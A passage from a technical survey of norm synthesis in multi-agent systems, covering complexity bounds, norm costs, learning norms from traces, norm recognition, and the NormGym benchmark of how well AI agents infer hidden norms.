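| Dynamic norm for a strategic prohibition | in 3EXPTIME |
| Dynamic norm for an existential ATL\* objective with *h* alternations | in (*h* + 1)-EXPTIME |
| Dynamic norm for a universal ATL\* objective with *h* alternations | in (*h* + 2)-EXPTIME |
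| Removing norms to meet an ATL\* objective | 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the objective, EXPTIME in the number of norms |

A static norm is a list of banned transitions or joint actions, no longer than the description of the system, so a program can check a proposed norm quickly. Shoham and Tennenholtz first proved that finding a static norm is NP-complete for one kind of objective, that agents can always get from one key state to another. Dynamic norms are harder to find, partly because they can be much larger. Huang and colleagues show that a CTL objective may need a number of norm states exponential in the size of the problem, but never more, which makes the search finite.

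For ATL\*, the complexity depends on how often "there is a strategy" alternates with "for all strategies". A strategic permission means that there is a strategy for A that works for all strategies of the others, which is one alternation. Putting "there is a norm" in front adds no alternation, because the formula already begins with "there is". A strategic prohibition means that for every strategy of A, the others have a response that prevents the outcome. This is also one alternation, but putting "there is a norm" in front adds a second, and with it another exponential. If A includes every agent, nobody is left to respond and the bound for prohibitions falls to 2EXPTIME.

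The two papers on this method state the general bound differently. The 2022 abstract gives (*k* + 1)-EXPTIME, with *k* usually 1 or 2, while the 2025 paper at one point gives (*h* + 2)-EXPTIME for the same result. The bounds are consistent if *k* includes the alternation that the norm may add and *h* does not. For universal objectives, *k* is then *h* + 1 and the bounds are equal. For existential objectives, *k* equals *h*, so the 2025 bound is one exponential too high, though that paper's introduction gives the tighter bound.

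All the ATL\* results about finding norms are upper bounds. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that these bounds cannot be improved but leave the proof to future work. In practice, agent 0 can also have too many moves for a program to list. With ten agents and five bannable actions each, there are 2⁵⁰ sets of bans, about a quadrillion.

Sometimes a system has too many norms. A checker can find which to remove by testing every subset, which takes about a million checks for 20 norms. Removing a norm gives more options both to the agents pursuing an objective and to those who could frustrate it, so the designer cannot assume that removing more norms will help.

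### What a norm costs

A norm that achieves its objective may still be too expensive. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* assigns costs to sets of bans. The costs can represent the expense of enforcement, the loss to the agents, or both. For example, if agent 1 at the crossroads is an ambulance, banning (*go*, 1) might cost 100 and banning (*go*, 2) only 1. The traffic light then costs 100 at its most expensive step and 50.5 on average. The two measures can differ greatly. A short pandemic lockdown has a high cost while it lasts but may have a low average cost over a long period.

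Limiting the cost of each step makes the design problem no harder. The designer removes every set of bans that costs more than the limit from agent 0's options, then checks as before. A program can find the lowest workable limit by halving the range of possible limits after each check. If banning everything costs 1,000 and adding a ban never lowers the cost, about ten checks are enough.

The average cost is harder to minimise. In the game mentioned earlier, a larger automaton always achieves a lower average, so no norm is best. The same is true of the crossroads. To let agent 1 cross again and again, the norm can ban (*go*, 2) at one step in every *n* and nothing at the others, and agent 1 can wait for that step. The average cost is 1/*n*, which the designer can always lower by adding a state. This makes agent 1 wait longer, which ψ₁ does not penalise. If the objective instead required a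 crossing at least once every ten steps, the lowest possible average would be 1/10, and a norm with ten states would achieve it.

Near-optimal norms exist for objectives of the form ⟨·A·⟩ψ, where ψ is a temporal formula without strategy operators. For any ε above zero, some finite norm achieves the objective with an average cost at most ε higher than that of any other norm that achieves it. The proof combines agent 0's game with a parity automaton for ψ and uses a known result about games with both a long-run average cost and a parity condition.

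*On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) also adds an agent that restricts others within a cost limit. This agent, the "demon", deletes transitions while a traveller moves through the system. In one example, a security engineer cuts off a user's routes to an administrator's module, at a cost of at most 2 per step. Checking whether the demon can achieve an objective is PSPACE-complete. But deleted transitions never return, so the demon could not operate a traffic light. A further logic adds an "angel" that can create transitions. The known upper bound for checking the full version of that logic is EXPSPACE.

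### Learning a norm from labelled traces

All these methods need a model of the system, which a designer may lack when other people have written the agents. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, start instead from recorded traces, each labelled by whether the behaviour met the objective. If the objective is to avoid collisions, a norm cannot simply forbid them, because no driver controls them directly. But the traces may show that collisions always happen at high speed, and a norm can forbid high speed.

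The task is to find a conditional norm with a deadline, of the kind described earlier, that every bad trace violates and no good trace does. A program can quickly check a proposed norm against the traces, but finding one is NP-complete. The proof translates Boolean satisfiability, in which every clause must contain at least one true literal, into traces. For prohibitions, each clause becomes a good trace in which a forbidden state follows the condition. The trace complies only if a deadline state occurs between the two, so choosing the deadlines amounts to choosing which literals are true. Finding the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit the traces is also NP-complete.

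Conditional norms cannot separate some sets of good and bad traces. For example, if the good trace is *s1*, *s2*, *s3* and the bad one is *s1*, *s1*, *s2*, *s3*, anything that violates a conditional norm in the bad trace also occurs in the good one. A norm automaton can separate them by counting visits to *s1*. Automata can separate any finite sets of good and bad traces that do not overlap, if necessary by memorising them, but a memorised list does not help classify new behaviour. The restricted form of conditional norms limits this kind of overfitting.

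A norm that fits every trace may still fail once in force, because the traces show how agents behaved without it, and agents may respond to it in ways that the traces do not contain. A speed limit might reduce collisions, or it might lead drivers to take another road and collide there.

### Can a newcomer work out the norm?

An agent that joins a running system has a similar problem, except that it can act as well as observe. Huang and colleagues assume that the newcomer knows a list of possible norms, one of which is in force. It observes part of each environment state but not the norm's state. They define two problems:

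- *Guaranteed recognition*: is there a number of steps after which the newcomer always knows which norm is in force, however it behaves?
- *Possible recognition*: is there at least one run that reveals the norm?

In their example, a new consumer joins a system in which a producer serves one consumer at a time. The newcomer knows the norm is either a fixed rotation or a first-in-first-out queue, and it can see who is waiting. If all consumers always want the same goods, both norms produce the same order of service forever, so neither kind of recognition succeeds.

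Recognition is possible if the newcomer may cancel its request and make a new one. Under the queue, other consumers can then come between the newcomer and the consumer it used to follow, while under the rotation the two keep adjacent turns. Recognition is not guaranteed, because the newcomer may never cancel. If the rotation skips every second consumer, however, it serves consumers in a different order from the queue, and the newcomer will recognise the norm whatever it does.

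A program can check guaranteed recognition in polynomial time. It follows two runs side by side, one under the actual norm and one under another norm on the list, for as long as they look the same to the newcomer. Recognition fails exactly when the two runs can look the same forever, which the program detects by finding a cycle. Checking possible recognition is harder (PSPACE-complete), because the program must track every combination of environment state and norm state that fits the observations, as a monitor with partial information does.

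Huang and colleagues' definition of possible recognition requires only that some run reveals the norm, and the other agents may have to make the right choices for that run to happen. This is weaker than their informal description, which says the newcomer can identify the norm by moving in a smart way. Guaranteeing recognition would require a strategy that works whatever the other agents do, as in ATL\*.

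### NormGym

Newcomers seldom have a list of possible norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out a hidden norm without such a list. In this benchmark, a newcomer joins several other agents in a grid world, such as a café, and has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can physically break the norm, but a red X then marks it for one step. Every agent can see the sanctions that others receive. The norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot rely on conventions it already knows.

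There are 50 norms in four families:

- *Access* (12 norms) restricts which places agents may enter, for example by closing one door. These norms are static.
- *Procedure* (11) restricts how or when an agent may act.
- *Coordination* (16) prescribes the shape of a queue.
- *Allocation* (11) governs shared resources, such as the order in which agents take seats.

Some of the procedure norms depend on the agent's history. One lets an agent sit down only after it has visited a marked zone, so it has the same automaton as the approval norm. Three others limit how many consecutive steps an agent may move. If the limit is two, the automaton needs states for zero, one and two consecutive moves, and a third move leads to the violation state. Another five depend on the turn number, which a cycle of two or three states can track.

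The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses an action and writes down what it thinks the norm is. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so there are sanctions to observe. The newcomer's final belief stays fixed for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it has not seen. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. "Joint success" means the newcomer completes the whole task without violating the norm.

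| Newcomer | Joint success, procedure norms | Joint success, all norms | Joint success, new layout | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.5% | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result per norm | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% |

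The figures are for the café, except in the fourth column. Four smaller open-weight models reached at most 4% joint success in either setting. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to work out the norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues kept the best result for each norm, so the human figures show that people can solve the tasks but don't measure how well a typical person does.

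The procedure column covers only 33 episodes per model, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a single episode. It also combines the history-dependent norms with others, such as a rule about walking clockwise. The scores therefore do not show whether norms about the past are harder to infer than norms about the present.

Li and colleagues also trained a separate reinforcement learner on each norm for a million steps. The penalty for a violation was 20 points, equal to the reward for completing both parts of the task. The better of two versions reached only 12.7% joint success. The other completed every task when violations and collisions were not penalised, but only 10.7% of tasks when they were, which resembles the stalling described earlier.

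The models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then changed little, although the models kept breaking the norm. They learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching others comply. For instance, from step 40 to step 96, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned during that time, but it revised the belief only when it received a sanction itself. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on a mixture of that and their own experience.

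Any one of those 173 moves was enough to refute the belief. A program that knew the 50 possible norms could run all their automata and discard each one whose verdicts disagreed with the sanctions. The models had to think of the candidates themselves, but the example shows that they also failed to discard a candidate that the evidence ruled out.

Training helped only a little when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on others from the same family. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% when the training covered both choosing permitted actions and judging the actions of others, but the model still almost never revised its beliefs after watching other agents. The benchmark is also easier than most real communities in some ways, since its norms never change and every violation brings an immediate public sanction. Where sanctions are rare or private,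 a newcomer would have to learn mainly from how others behave, and these models used that evidence least.
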